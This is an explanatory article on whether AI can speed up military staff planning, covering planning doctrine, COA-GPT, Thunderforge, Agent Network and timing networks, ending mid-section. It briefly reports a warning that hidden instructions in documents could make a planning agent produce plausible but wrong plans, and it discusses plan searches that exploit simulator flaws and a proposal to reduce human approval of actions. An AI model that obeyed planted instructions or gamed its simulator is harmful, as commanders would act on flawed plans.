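# Machine-speed military planning: can AI outpace human staffs in multi-domain war?

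## How a military staff plans, and what "machine speed" claims

Machine-speed military planning means using artificial intelligence to draft plans, time the actions in them and revise both faster than a human staff can. The software ranges from language models that search and write planning documents to AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The American Department of War has started to field such tools. An article in War on the Rocks, a journal of defence commentary, describes Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026. Agent Network continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still choose the targets. In August the department gave its workforce a military version of ChatGPT for document-heavy planning and logistics work.

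How much difference such tools can make depends on the work they would take over, which is the work of a staff.

### What a staff is for

A staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information, prepare plans and write orders for a commander. Armies have staffs because no one person can keep track of the enemy, the condition of every friendly unit, the terrain and the fuel supply while also making the decisions. According to War on the Rocks, armies divide this mental load among staff sections, each of which handles part of the information and gives the commander a judgement about it.

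The basic unit of this work is the running estimate, one section's continuously updated assessment of the facts and assumptions in its field. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives the example of a brigade with 200,000 gallons of fuel. The staff officer deduces that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, and concludes that it should request 400,000 gallons more and set a line beyond which it will not advance, in case the fuel does not come. The fuel figure is of little use to a commander without the deduction and the conclusion, but staffs often report only the figure. According to War on the Rocks, the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need to decide.

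Few of the people in a division headquarters write plans. According to Major John Harrell's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning in large-scale combat, an American division is authorised nine people in its plans cell and five in its future operations cell, in a headquarters that can number more than 580. The cells split the work by time. Current operations controls today's fight, future operations prepares the next one, and plans looks beyond that. Harrell illustrates the need for this split with the 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944, which within about ten days landed, passed through another division's lines, crossed a river and attacked the port of Cherbourg. Under the present organisation, one cell would have run the passage through friendly lines while another finished the orders for the river crossing and the plans cell worked on the attacks to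 follow.

### The seven steps of the military decision-making process

The American army's main planning procedure is the military decision-making process. It has seven steps, which a staff normally takes in order but may revisit as it learns more. Suppose a corps orders a division to cross a river 72 hours from now.

1. Receipt of mission. The division alerts its planners, collects maps and the corps order, updates its running estimates and works out how much time it has. The commander gives initial guidance, and an early warning lets the brigades start their own planning.
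2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the task requires, which forces are available, what it knows and what it has to assume. The result is a mission statement that covers who, what, when, where and why, but seldom how.
3. Course of action development. The staff devises several ways to do it, perhaps a crossing in the north, a crossing in the south, or a feint at one with the main effort at the other.
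4. Course of action analysis. The staff wargames each option: it talks through its own moves, the enemy's reactions and its own replies, and keeps a record.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff sets the options side by side and judges them against criteria that it agreed beforehand.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, often with changes.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

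Under a U.S. Army rule, a headquarters should keep no more than a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and leave the rest to the units below it. In the river example, the division gets 24 hours. Each brigade then has 48, of which it may keep 16, and a battalion may keep a little under 11 of the remaining 32. If the division overruns, the units below it have less time to plan. Within the headquarters' own share, a rule of thumb gives half to the first three steps and half to the last four. Course of action development takes some 15 to 20 per cent, or roughly four to five of the division's 24 hours. A headquarters without dedicated planners has less time to plan than its share implies, because the guide suggests leaving three to four hours between steps so that staff members can attend to the fight already under way.

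Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell in a division takes about two days to complete the whole process, though this varies, and calls it unrealistic to do so every day, especially with several courses of action. When the situation changes during an operation, staffs can adjust an existing order through a shorter procedure, the rapid decision-making and synchronisation process.

Many staffs do not follow the full sequence. A 2015 Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, warned that planning time is often extremely limited and that units then omit steps. Harrell, drawing on observations by the trainers who watch American headquarters on exercise, reports that most divisions skip course of action analysis, so a conceptual plan goes straight to publication without the detail the fighting units need. Any comparison between software and a human staff therefore has to specify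 whether the staff followed all seven steps or skipped some to meet a deadline.

### What a course of action must contain, and the tests it must pass

A course of action is one possible plan for a military problem. *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for air operations involving more than one service, requires a course of action to cover what type of action will occur and why, who will take it, when it will begin and how long it will last, where it will happen, and how the commander will use the forces. The plan may be broad or detailed, depending on the time available.

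Planners then check each course of action against five tests: suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness. In ordinary staff usage, a suitable plan accomplishes the mission within the commander's guidance, and a feasible one fits the time, space and resources available. An acceptable plan is worth its likely losses and risk. Distinguishable plans differ enough from each other to give the commander a real choice. A complete plan answers all the basic questions.

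Evaluations of planning software sometimes call a course of action "viable", meaning that a commander could carry it out within the limits of fuel, time, range, forces and orders. This is close to "feasible". A viable plan can still be bad because the losses or expense would be too great, or because it would not achieve what the commander wants.

Planners use wargaming to test a plan on paper against what the enemy might do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them to test each option against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy action. Well before the current generation of AI, the Joint Chiefs also expected that automation and computer modelling might make this step faster and more accurate.

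### The air tasking cycle

Air forces plan to a fixed rhythm. Their main product is the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft for a set period, normally 24 hours, and the procedure that produces it has six stages:

1. Objectives, effects and guidance. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation, sets priorities and decides how much of the air effort each should get.
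2. Target development. Planners screen the targets that different parts of the force propose and merge them into one ranked list.
3. Weaponeering and allocation. Specialists match weapons and aircraft to targets and build an attack plan that accounts for refuelling, enemy air defences and reconnaissance. The services normally report which aircraft they can offer at least 36 hours before the order takes effect.
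4. Production and dissemination. The air operations centre writes the order and the accompanying airspace rules and sends them out.
5. Execution planning and force execution. Crews prepare and fly the missions, and the centre redirects them where necessary.
6. Assessment. Analysts work out what the missions achieved, which informs the next round of guidance.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give 72 to 96 hours as the normal planning cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) gives 44 to 96 hours and attributes the length to physical constraints. Ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan their missions, and the aircraft may have to fly a long way from their bases.

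According to the U.S. Air Force, aircraft can hit a newly discovered target within minutes of the information arriving, and the idea that air power needs three days' notice is a misperception. Aircraft do this by departing from the order during its execution stage, a practice called dynamic targeting. Dynamic targeting relies on the aircraft, fuel and weapons that the slower planning cycle has already put in the right places.

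### Operations in several domains

A multi-domain operation combines actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Stenson (2022) listed these five domains in *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine*, when the American army made such operations its central concept. The Army's own definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), focuses more on purpose: the use of joint and Army capabilities to "create and exploit relative advantages" and defeat enemy forces. The idea is less new than the name, since land forces already rely on satellite positioning, satellite communications and reconnaissance that they do not control, as the defence news site Breaking Defense noted in its account of the doctrine manual.

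Such operations demand a lot of synchronisation, which means arranging actions in time and place so that each happens when the others need it. At the river, a cyber operation might have to disrupt an air-defence network before aircraft arrive, the aircraft might have to suppress enemy guns before the bridging units reach the bank, and a satellite might have to pass overhead early enough to show whether the guns have moved. If the bridging units are two hours late, every action timed to help them happens too early.

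Staffs track this on a synchronisation matrix, a grid with time along one side and forces or functions along the other. According to Harrell, a plans cell fills in the grid day by day, and the future operations cell then refines it into blocks of two or four hours. Requests for supporting effects go in 72 to 96 hours ahead. However, different parts of the force plan on different schedules. Most space assets have their own tasking order, according to the U.S. Air Force, while many cyber and long-range transport assets run on other cycles and special operations forces mostly work through dynamic targeting. Each added specialty brings expertise and, as War on the Rocks observes, one more interface that somebody has to reconcile with the others.

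### Boyd's loop

Much of the language about speed in war comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist. Boyd described a contest between opponents as a repeated loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees another aircraft, uses training and experience to make sense of what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the pilot has to observe again. Orientation, the step in which the pilot makes sense of the situation, shapes the other three. Boyd extended the loop from air combat to armies and their commanders, and argued that a side that gets through it faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. People have long debated whether this happens in real wars.

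### Four things that "faster" can mean

Writers on military AI use "faster" for at least four different quantities.

Latency is the time between asking a question and getting the first usable answer. It is normally three to four days for an air tasking order and about two days for a division's plan.

Throughput is the number of plans or decisions produced in a given time. An air operations centre issues an order every day, even though each takes several days to make, because it works on several at once. The U.S. Air Force counts at least five in progress at any moment: one each in strategy development, detailed planning, production and execution, and at least one under assessment. A headquarters could double its throughput by adding a second planning team and still wait just as long for any particular plan.

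The decision cycle runs from noticing a change to acting on it and seeing the result. Planning is one part of the cycle, which also includes collecting information, getting approval, sending orders, moving forces and assessing the results. Assessing the results alone can take days, because analysts have to gather reports from many sources.

Tempo is how fast a force acts relative to its opponent. If one side completes a cycle in six hours and the other in twelve, the first has a tempo ratio of two. If both then halve their cycle times, each is faster by the other three measures, but the ratio is still two.

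Timing a planning tool measures its latency, or its throughput if it produces several options in a batch. Concluding that the tool also shortens the decision cycle or raises tempo requires further assumptions.

### The case for machine speed

The fullest recent statement of the case is *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for Scale AI. The company has a commercial interest in the argument because it is developing planning agents for the Department of War through a project called Thunderforge. The paper calls for agents that can plan, test and execute complex actions at "speeds no human staff can match". Military officers and commentators have made parts of the same argument, usually with more reservations. The full case depends on six premises.

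1. Software produces usable options faster than a staff. War on the Rocks cites a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, where human planners took about 19. The important word in the premise is "usable": the options have to be ones that a commander could adopt, perhaps after some repair by experienced planners.

2. Software can time actions across domains and keep the timing current. Tadross and Jonker envisage "living plans" that adjust themselves as the battlefield changes, after agents have run thousands of simulations overnight to look for weak assumptions. In the river example, the software would notice the late bridging units and retime the aircraft, the guns and the cyber operation to suit.

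3. Producing plans is what slows a headquarters. Tadross and Jonker blame manual, step-by-step procedures which, they write, have not fundamentally changed since Napoleon codified the general staff system in 1803, and which yield binders that take two years to write. If the drafting and updating of plans takes up most of the delay, automating it should shorten the whole decision cycle.

4. People can still judge the output. On this view the officer's job moves from building the analysis to questioning it. Tadross and Jonker would also shift commanders from "in the loop", where a person must approve each action, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can stop it. They regard manual review of every piece of data as a fatal bottleneck, and hold that commanders who give it up remain in control because they set the intent and direct the logic of the machines.

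5. Deciding faster than the opponent brings advantage. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an Italian army major who is otherwise wary of reducing war to numbers, counts the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions among the most critical capabilities in military operations. He argues that forces in every domain now need to act effectively first. Tadross and Jonker compare the advantage to a game of chess in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's.

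6. The dangers of fast cycles do not outweigh the gain. A fast cycle can carry a mistake into action before anyone catches it, and two forces that react to each other within minutes leave their governments little time to intervene. Tadross and Jonker answer that rigorous testing can keep agents within the rules of engagement and that a visible lead in decision-making would deter an attack. They add that China is already reorganising its forces around similar systems, so that in their view holding back carries a danger of its own.

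## How software generates courses of action

The case for machine-speed planning assumes that software can produce usable options faster than a staff. How far a commander can rely on those options depends on how the software generates them. Planning software uses three kinds of method: search and optimisation over a formal model of the forces and their limits; language models prompted with doctrine, orders and data; and groups of AI agents that draft plans and test them in simulation. Real systems often combine these methods.

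A small problem with no enemy is enough to compare what each can guarantee. Suppose craters close the runway at an air base while ten of its aircraft are in the air. Six are fighters with fuel for another 500 km, and four are transports with fuel for another 1,500 km. Three other bases have room.

| Base | Distance | Free places | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 km | 4 | Long enough for both types |
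| East | 450 km | 4 | Too short for the transports |
| South | 900 km | 6 | Long enough for both types |

The staff wants every aircraft to land safely with the least total flying.

### Search and optimisation

An optimiser needs the problem in mathematical form. Let xᵢⱼ be the number of aircraft of type i that go to base j, and dⱼ the distance to that base. The optimiser minimises the total distance, Σ dⱼxᵢⱼ, under four conditions:

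- Every aircraft goes to some base.
- No base receives more aircraft than it has places.
- xᵢⱼ is zero wherever the distance exceeds the fuel of that type.
- No transport goes to East.

Only six allocations meet all four conditions. The best sends two fighters and two transports to North, the other four fighters to East and the other two transports to South, for a total of 4,800 km. An obvious alternative is to give the nearest base to the fighters, because they are short of fuel. That sends four fighters to North, two to East and all the transports to South, for a total of 5,700 km.

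A person can compare six allocations by hand. With 100 different aircraft and ten bases, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so an optimiser has to discard large groups of them at once. If it has found a plan with a total distance of 4,800 km, for instance, it can drop any partial plan that is already certain to exceed that distance.

If the search runs to the end, it guarantees that the plan stays within the stated limits and that no permitted plan is better, or it proves that no plan exists. If East closed as well, for example, the six fighters could reach only the four places at North, and the optimiser would report that the task was impossible. On large problems, planners may stop the search early. They can still get a plan that respects the limits, but without proof that it is the best one.

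These guarantees cover only what is in the model. If nobody has recorded that East lacks ground crews for fighters, the optimiser will send four fighters there. Building the model takes time and skill, and some military aims, such as keeping an opponent uncertain, are hard to express as an equation. Optimisation is still the established standard for well-defined tasks such as choosing a flight path. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares AI methods with it for planning a route through defended airspace.

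### Language models working from a prompt

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. A planner can give it an order, some doctrine and a list of forces in ordinary language instead of equations, and it will adapt its answer to them without further training. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

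A well-documented example is COA-GPT, an experimental planning assistant from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Its scores are therefore out of date, but its design shows the inputs and outputs of such a system.

COA-GPT took its main inputs as text. The mission was to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective at given coordinates. The terrain description named four bridges and gave the coordinates of each exit. A list gave the identification number, type, allegiance and exact position of every unit on both sides, but no fuel or ammunition figures. A real staff would hardly ever know the exact position of every enemy unit. One version also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

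The standing instructions defined the model's role as a commander's assistant. It had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The doctrine in the prompt was only a few sentences naming the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks.

The model returned its plan in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. Each course of action had a name, an overview of the strategy and one command for each unit. The template required the overview to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that human planners apply. The model assessed its own plan against these tests, and the system that Goecks and Waytowich describe has no separate program to check the explanation.

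The system then drew the plan on a map, and a person could ask for changes in plain English. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich chose two requests in advance and applied both to every plan. The first was for both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy's aircraft. The second was to assign only the scout unit to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery.

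Once a person had approved a plan, the system ran it several times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units faced 17 enemy units. The enemy ground forces moved to fixed defensive positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat across a bridge.

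For comparison, Goecks and Waytowich used published results from two programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error over many simulated battles. One had also learned from a series of exercises built around a single human demonstration. A human expert played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard.

Given only text and no feedback, COA-GPT outscored the trained programs on average. The version that also received the image matched them without feedback and outscored them with it. Feedback raised the scores and made them less variable, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert's average. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were heavier because its units followed a single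 order for the whole battle, whereas the expert and the trained programs could issue new orders throughout.

Each version's score is based on 50 simulated battles, but these were five plans run ten times each in a game with little randomness, so the effective sample is closer to five. Some of the gain from feedback came from the person, whose second request supplied much of the tactical idea. COA-GPT wrote plans in seconds, or in a few minutes with a person's comments, but nobody timed a staff on the same problem. The speed comparison was with a reinforcement-learning program that had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. Gallitelli, who took COA-GPT as a case study, recommends using such systems as tools and leaving the decision to people.

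### Why a fluent plan can break a limit

COA-GPT received no fuel figures, so its plans had no set fuel limit to violate. The rebasing problem does have fuel limits. A language model might propose sending all six fighters to South because South has the most room and would keep the squadron together. The proposal would sound reasonable, since staff papers often give such reasons, but the fighters would run out of fuel 400 km short of the runway.

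The model can make this mistake because it receives the distance and the fuel figure as text and can write a plausible sentence without comparing them. Limits that depend on several decisions are harder to satisfy. Once a model has filled East, for example, it has to account for that when it places the next aircraft, perhaps several pages later. Recent models handle such arithmetic far more reliably than GPT-4 Turbo did, particularly when they can run code. They can still make errors, and a flawed plan can look as polished as a sound one.

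A constraint checker deals with this. It is a separate, conventional program, and it works in four steps:

1. The language model writes its plan as data as well as prose, recording which aircraft goes to which base and when.
2. The checker looks up the fuel, distances and parking places in the force's own databases, so that it does not depend on figures the model may have copied wrongly.
3. It calculates each limit. South is 900 km away and the fighters have fuel for 500 km, so all six flights fail.
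4. It sends the list of failures back to the model, which redrafts the plan. The exchange continues until a draft passes or a person steps in.

The second draft might send all six fighters to East and fail because East has only four places. A third might put four fighters at East, two at North and all the transports at South. That draft passes, but it needs 6,000 km of flying, 1,200 km more than the optimiser's plan. The check only confirms that a plan keeps within the stated limits, so a much better one may still exist. If East closed, the model could go on redrafting indefinitely, whereas an optimiser would prove that no valid plan exists.

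Designers can combine the methods more closely by having the language model translate the staff's request into formal conditions and leaving the allocation to an optimiser. The main risk is then mistranslation. If the staff asks to keep the six fighters together "if possible" but the model records this as an absolute rule, the optimiser will report that no plan exists, because no base within range has room for all six.

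In the Nellis trial, according to War on the Rocks, experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine's options unworkable. A checker with good data could take over much of the work on physical limits, but it cannot test an assumption until someone has noticed it and written it down.

The checker also has to examine every plan, because a language model that has answered correctly before may give a different answer the next time. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about possible military uses and found that its suggestions changed when they repeated a conversation on another day. They regard this inconsistency as a major concern, and also conclude that language models would need to be connected to other tools for logistics work such as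 route planning and supply.

For *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft courses of action for a battalion, a task for which the American government had sought proposals from small businesses in 2024. They further trained a model on manuals and other military documents, then tested the system on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It showed promise in producing effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent, it sometimes misinterpreted data, and it was difficult to integrate with other systems. Its most notable weakness was that it did not handle maps and other graphics reliably. The researchers recommend caution in deploying commercial tools for this work, more specialised training and better use of visual data.

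Maps matter because land plans depend heavily on the shape of the ground. Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade of the 101st Airborne Division has introduced AI into all its staff sections, also found that spatial reasoning was the weak point. He says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and are therefore poor at developing courses of action. COA-GPT's results partly fit this view, since adding an image of the map did not improve its first drafts.

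Another brigade used AI more narrowly. Its officers describe, in an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, how they used an AI tool to generate awkward questions about their plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. People developed the courses of action themselves, which the officers call the most important finding of the exercise. The two brigades' accounts are professional judgements about particular tools. They are useful evidence of how officers work with language models, but they cannot show how well a newer model with a map database and a checker would perform.

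### Agents that draft plans and simulate them

An agent-based system divides the work among several programs, each with its own instructions and tools. One may read the order, another query a fuel database and a third run a simulation. Most of these programs are built around language models, and other software passes tasks between them and tracks what they have done.

A team writing in Small Wars Journal tried this division of labour on mission analysis, the second step of the army's planning process. A "combined" agent, modelled on a headquarters' executive officer, merged the output of two others, one of which studied the enemy and the terrain. It then produced a timeline, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. A fourth agent turned these products into a briefing. Such a chain is quick, but the fourth agent had no access to the original scenario, so it could not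 tell whether an earlier agent had misread it. Adding agents makes a plan more reliable only if some of them can check the work against an independent source.

Simulation can provide part of that check. In the rebasing problem, a constraint checker will pass a fighter's flight to East because the 450 km distance is within the fighter's 500 km range. A simulator can run the flight many times with different winds, and the fighter fails to arrive whenever a headwind cuts its range by more than a tenth. Every permitted allocation sends at least two fighters to East, so the staff needs a tanker or a closer airfield rather than a different allocation.

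COA-GPT simulated a plan only after a person had approved it, and did not use the results in further drafting. Agents can instead run a plan, read the result, change the plan and run it again. If a plan succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, its estimated success rate in the simulation is 70 per cent, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance variation between runs. If the simulated enemy is too passive, as the one in StarCraft II was, the true success rate could be far lower, and more runs would not reveal the error.

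Picking the highest-scoring plan from thousands of simulated ones makes this worse. Some plans score highly only because they exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as an enemy that never moves its reserves, and the more plans the agents try, the more likely they are to find such a flaw. Staffs therefore need to test the leading plans against a different simulator or a human opponent.

### An architecture for the whole process

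*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how these methods might fit together across an entire planning process. Park works at South Korea's Ministry of National Defense and Kim at the country's defence research agency. The paper proposes a different technique for each stage and advises against a single model that turns raw data directly into a plan, because commanders need to see the reasons for a recommendation.

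The design starts by mapping the battlefield. Simple rules pick out the main features of the area, image-recognition software builds a layered map of roads, rivers and high ground, and the system adds the weather. Another model learns how the enemy's doctrine would normally arrange its forces, fits that pattern to the terrain and corrects it with live sightings. It then estimates where unseen units are likely to be. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

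A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the purpose, the assigned tasks and any implied tasks. The system uses the order and the map to generate several courses of action, runs each against the enemy's expected plan in an AI wargame, and ranks them by criteria such as probability of success and expected damage. The commander sees the ranking with an explanation and chooses a course of action.

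Park and colleagues present a design, illustrate it with a simplified battalion attack, and leave validation by simulation to future work. Their claim that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given the right data, is therefore an untested expectation. They also acknowledge open problems with data availability and performance under uncertainty.

Such a test would need to examine two weaknesses in the design. First, a wrong guess about an unseen unit can distort the ranking, because the guess becomes part of the map used in the wargame, and the wargame determines the ranking. Park and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for the greatest precision in mission analysis. Second, the wargame tests friendly plans against the most likely enemy action but not the most dangerous one, which could decide the battle even if it is unlikely.

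### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is the main American attempt to build agents for campaign planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American military, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system was to combine Scale AI's agents with a software platform from the defence company Anduril and language models from Microsoft. Defense One (2025) reported that the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. The unit did not disclose the contract's value. Its statement confirms the contract, the partners and the intended uses, but describes only what the software will do.

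Most public information about how Thunderforge works comes from Scale AI. The company's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes three layers: an interface where planners type requests in ordinary language, agents that pass the requests to other software and interpret the results, and simulation models the military already trusts. One of the first models is SAFE-SiM, a simulator from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that covers operations from the seabed to space. After a run, agents can write up the findings and start further runs with changed assumptions.

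The company says the department has hundreds of specialised models that need expert operators, can take days to run and produce results that are hard to interpret. It says this kind of modelling is often the first thing staffs abandon in a crisis. If agents could operate the models correctly, ordinary planners could get answers without waiting for a specialist. But they would lose the specialist's ability to spot a badly framed question, unless the staff arranged for a specialist to review the runs.

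Scale AI says that testing is under way at both commands and that the tools can cut the validation of a course of action from weeks or months to hours or days. In a sponsored advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, it also claims a 36 per cent saving in planning time. Other capabilities are still promises. Tadross and Jonker write that agents "will be designed" to run simulations overnight, and the company's longer paper acknowledges that "living plans" are not yet a capability. Scale AI also concedes that standard measures of AI reliability remain immature, and warns that an enemy could hide instructions in the documents an agent reads, causing it to produce plausible but wrong courses of action.

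Agent Network has stronger official backing, although its connection with planning is less clear. Under the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, the project was to develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The announcement of its launch on 25 June, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, was narrower and concentrated on giving commanders options quickly. Defense One (2026) described these as targeting options and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

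According to the official release, the Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies the military's Maven Smart System for targeting and command, and Lumbra, a newer company. The department says people still choose the targets.

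The release contains no test results. "Within seconds" is the department's own description of the speed, and the department does not say how many of the options prove viable. According to the release, testing and operational evaluation will take place during development and fielding. The release also does not define "option," which could mean a full course of action or a short list of responses to something a sensor has detected. The short list is much easier to produce in seconds. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the department also expects the supervised agents to support operational planning.

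A month before the launch, the department's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the department's general AI platform already had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents. His examples were searching federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, which are tasks of finding and explaining documents. He also described work with the Indo-Pacific command on a decision tool for supplies and the risks to them. He did not mention Thunderforge, which belongs to a different office.

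## How actions in several domains are timed to fit together

The second premise in the case for machine speed is that software can time actions across domains and keep the timing current. Checking whether a set of timings fits together is a well-understood mathematical problem that a computer can solve in seconds, even for a large plan. The problem is much harder when the software must also choose which units to use. Keeping a plan current also depends on things outside the software, such as how fast a crew can get ready and who has the authority to give an order.

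In a simple example, a ship has broken down where hostile boats might approach it, and a tug will reach it in 90 to 120 minutes. An aircraft takes 25 to 35 minutes to get there and can stay for 60 minutes before it has to return for fuel. The first aircraft takes off at minute 0, and the commander wants continuous air cover from the time it arrives until the tug does.

### The matrix that staffs draw by hand

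Staffs usually work out such timings on a synchronisation matrix, a grid of time against forces or functions. In training material from Marine Corps University, planners start the matrix while developing a course of action. They enter the main events of each stage, add detail during the wargame, and use the matrix to record whether the course of action is viable. If the commander picks that course of action, the matrix becomes the basis for the checklist the headquarters uses to run the operation.

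A matrix for the ship might look like this, with two other tasks that the same headquarters is running:

| | Minutes 0–30 | 30–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug | On its way | On its way | On its way | Arrives | Tows the ship |
| First aircraft | Takes off at 0 | On guard | On guard, leaves from 85 | Flies home | Refuels |
| Second aircraft | Ready at base | Takes off by 50 | Arrives by 85 | On guard | Flies home |
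| Third aircraft | Ready at base | Ready at base | Ready at base | Takes off at 90 | Escorts a supply convoy |
| Satellite link | Carries video | Carries video | Carries video | Carries video | Booking ends at 130 |
| Cyber team | Prepares | Prepares | Prepares | Prepares | Disrupts a coastal radar as the convoy passes |

The grid shows everyone's actions on one page but not the reasons for their timing. For example, it doesn't record that the second aircraft has to take off by minute 50 because the first may have to leave at minute 85. If the tug is late, someone who remembers the reasoning has to work out which other boxes to change.

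### The same plan as a network

A temporal network records those reasons. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) sets out the standard form. Each event, such as a take-off or an arrival, is a point in time, and each limit is an interval within which the gap between two points must fall. If an aircraft takes off at X and arrives at Y, the limit on its flight time might be 25 ≤ Y − X ≤ 35. A network with at most one interval between any two events is a simple temporal network. It is consistent if at least one set of times satisfies every limit.

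The take-off deadline for the second aircraft shows how the calculation works. In the least favourable case, the first aircraft arrives at minute 25 and leaves at minute 85, while the second needs the full 35 minutes to get there. Let Z be minute 0, L the second aircraft's take-off and A its arrival. The two limits are:

- A − Z ≤ 85, because the second aircraft has to arrive before the first one leaves.
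- L − A ≤ −35, because it has to take off at least 35 minutes before it needs to be there.

Adding them gives L − Z ≤ 50, so the second aircraft must take off by minute 50. Dechter and colleagues draw each limit as an arrow between two events, with the number as the arrow's length. The deadline is the length of the shortest route from Z to L, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the corresponding limit for every pair of events in the plan.

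A simple temporal network is consistent, meaning some schedule satisfies all its limits, if and only if it has no loop whose lengths add up to less than zero. Suppose the second crew cannot be ready before minute 55, which adds the limit Z − L ≤ −55. The loop from Z to A to L and back to Z then adds up to 85 − 35 − 55 = −5, so the plan is five minutes short and no schedule can satisfy all three limits.

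The second aircraft can also take off too early. If it reaches the ship in 25 minutes, it has to leave 85 minutes after take-off, and the tug may not arrive until minute 120. It should therefore take off no earlier than minute 35, which gives its squadron a window from minute 35 to minute 50.

The time for the full calculation grows with the cube of the number of events. A plan with 1,000 events needs about a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. *Simple Temporal Networks* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2021) surveys similarly efficient methods for related jobs, such as checking each new limit as a planner adds it. Engineers already use these networks in planning for robots and in industrial and health-care systems. Checking the timing of a fixed plan is therefore unlikely to slow a headquarters down.

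### Choosing which unit does what

In the example so far, the choice of aircraft to guard the ship has been fixed. A real staff might also have a helicopter that arrives later but stays longer, or a patrol boat that could do the whole job if it left now, and each option has its own time limits.

Dechter and colleagues illustrate the effect of such choices with two commuters. John either drives to work in 30 to 40 minutes or takes a bus for at least an hour. Fred either drives in 20 to 30 minutes or joins a carpool that takes 40 to 50. These options give four combinations, each a simple temporal network. Given the other facts known about the two men's morning, every combination is possible except the one in which John takes the bus and Fred joins the carpool.

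Four combinations are easy to check, but a plan with 20 tasks has about 95 trillion if any of five units could do each task. Dechter and colleagues report a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, even with no more than two intervals for any pair of events. This means nobody has found a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Software can still do well on many real plans by discarding bad options early, as an optimiser does in the rebasing problem. When timing actions, it drops every plan whose first few choices already produce a negative loop. But planners cannot count on the search finishing by a fixed deadline.

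### When durations are uncertain

The basic consistency test treats every duration as if the planners could choose it. In the ship example, it would let the second aircraft take off as late as minute 70. That works if the first aircraft arrives at minute 35 and leaves at minute 95, and the second takes 25 minutes to get there. But if the first arrives sooner and the second takes longer, the ship is unguarded for 20 minutes.

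The calculation that gave a window from minute 35 to minute 50 avoided this by assuming the worst case for each limit. Researchers call a plan strongly controllable if one fixed timetable, such as taking off at minute 45 here, works however long the uncertain actions take.

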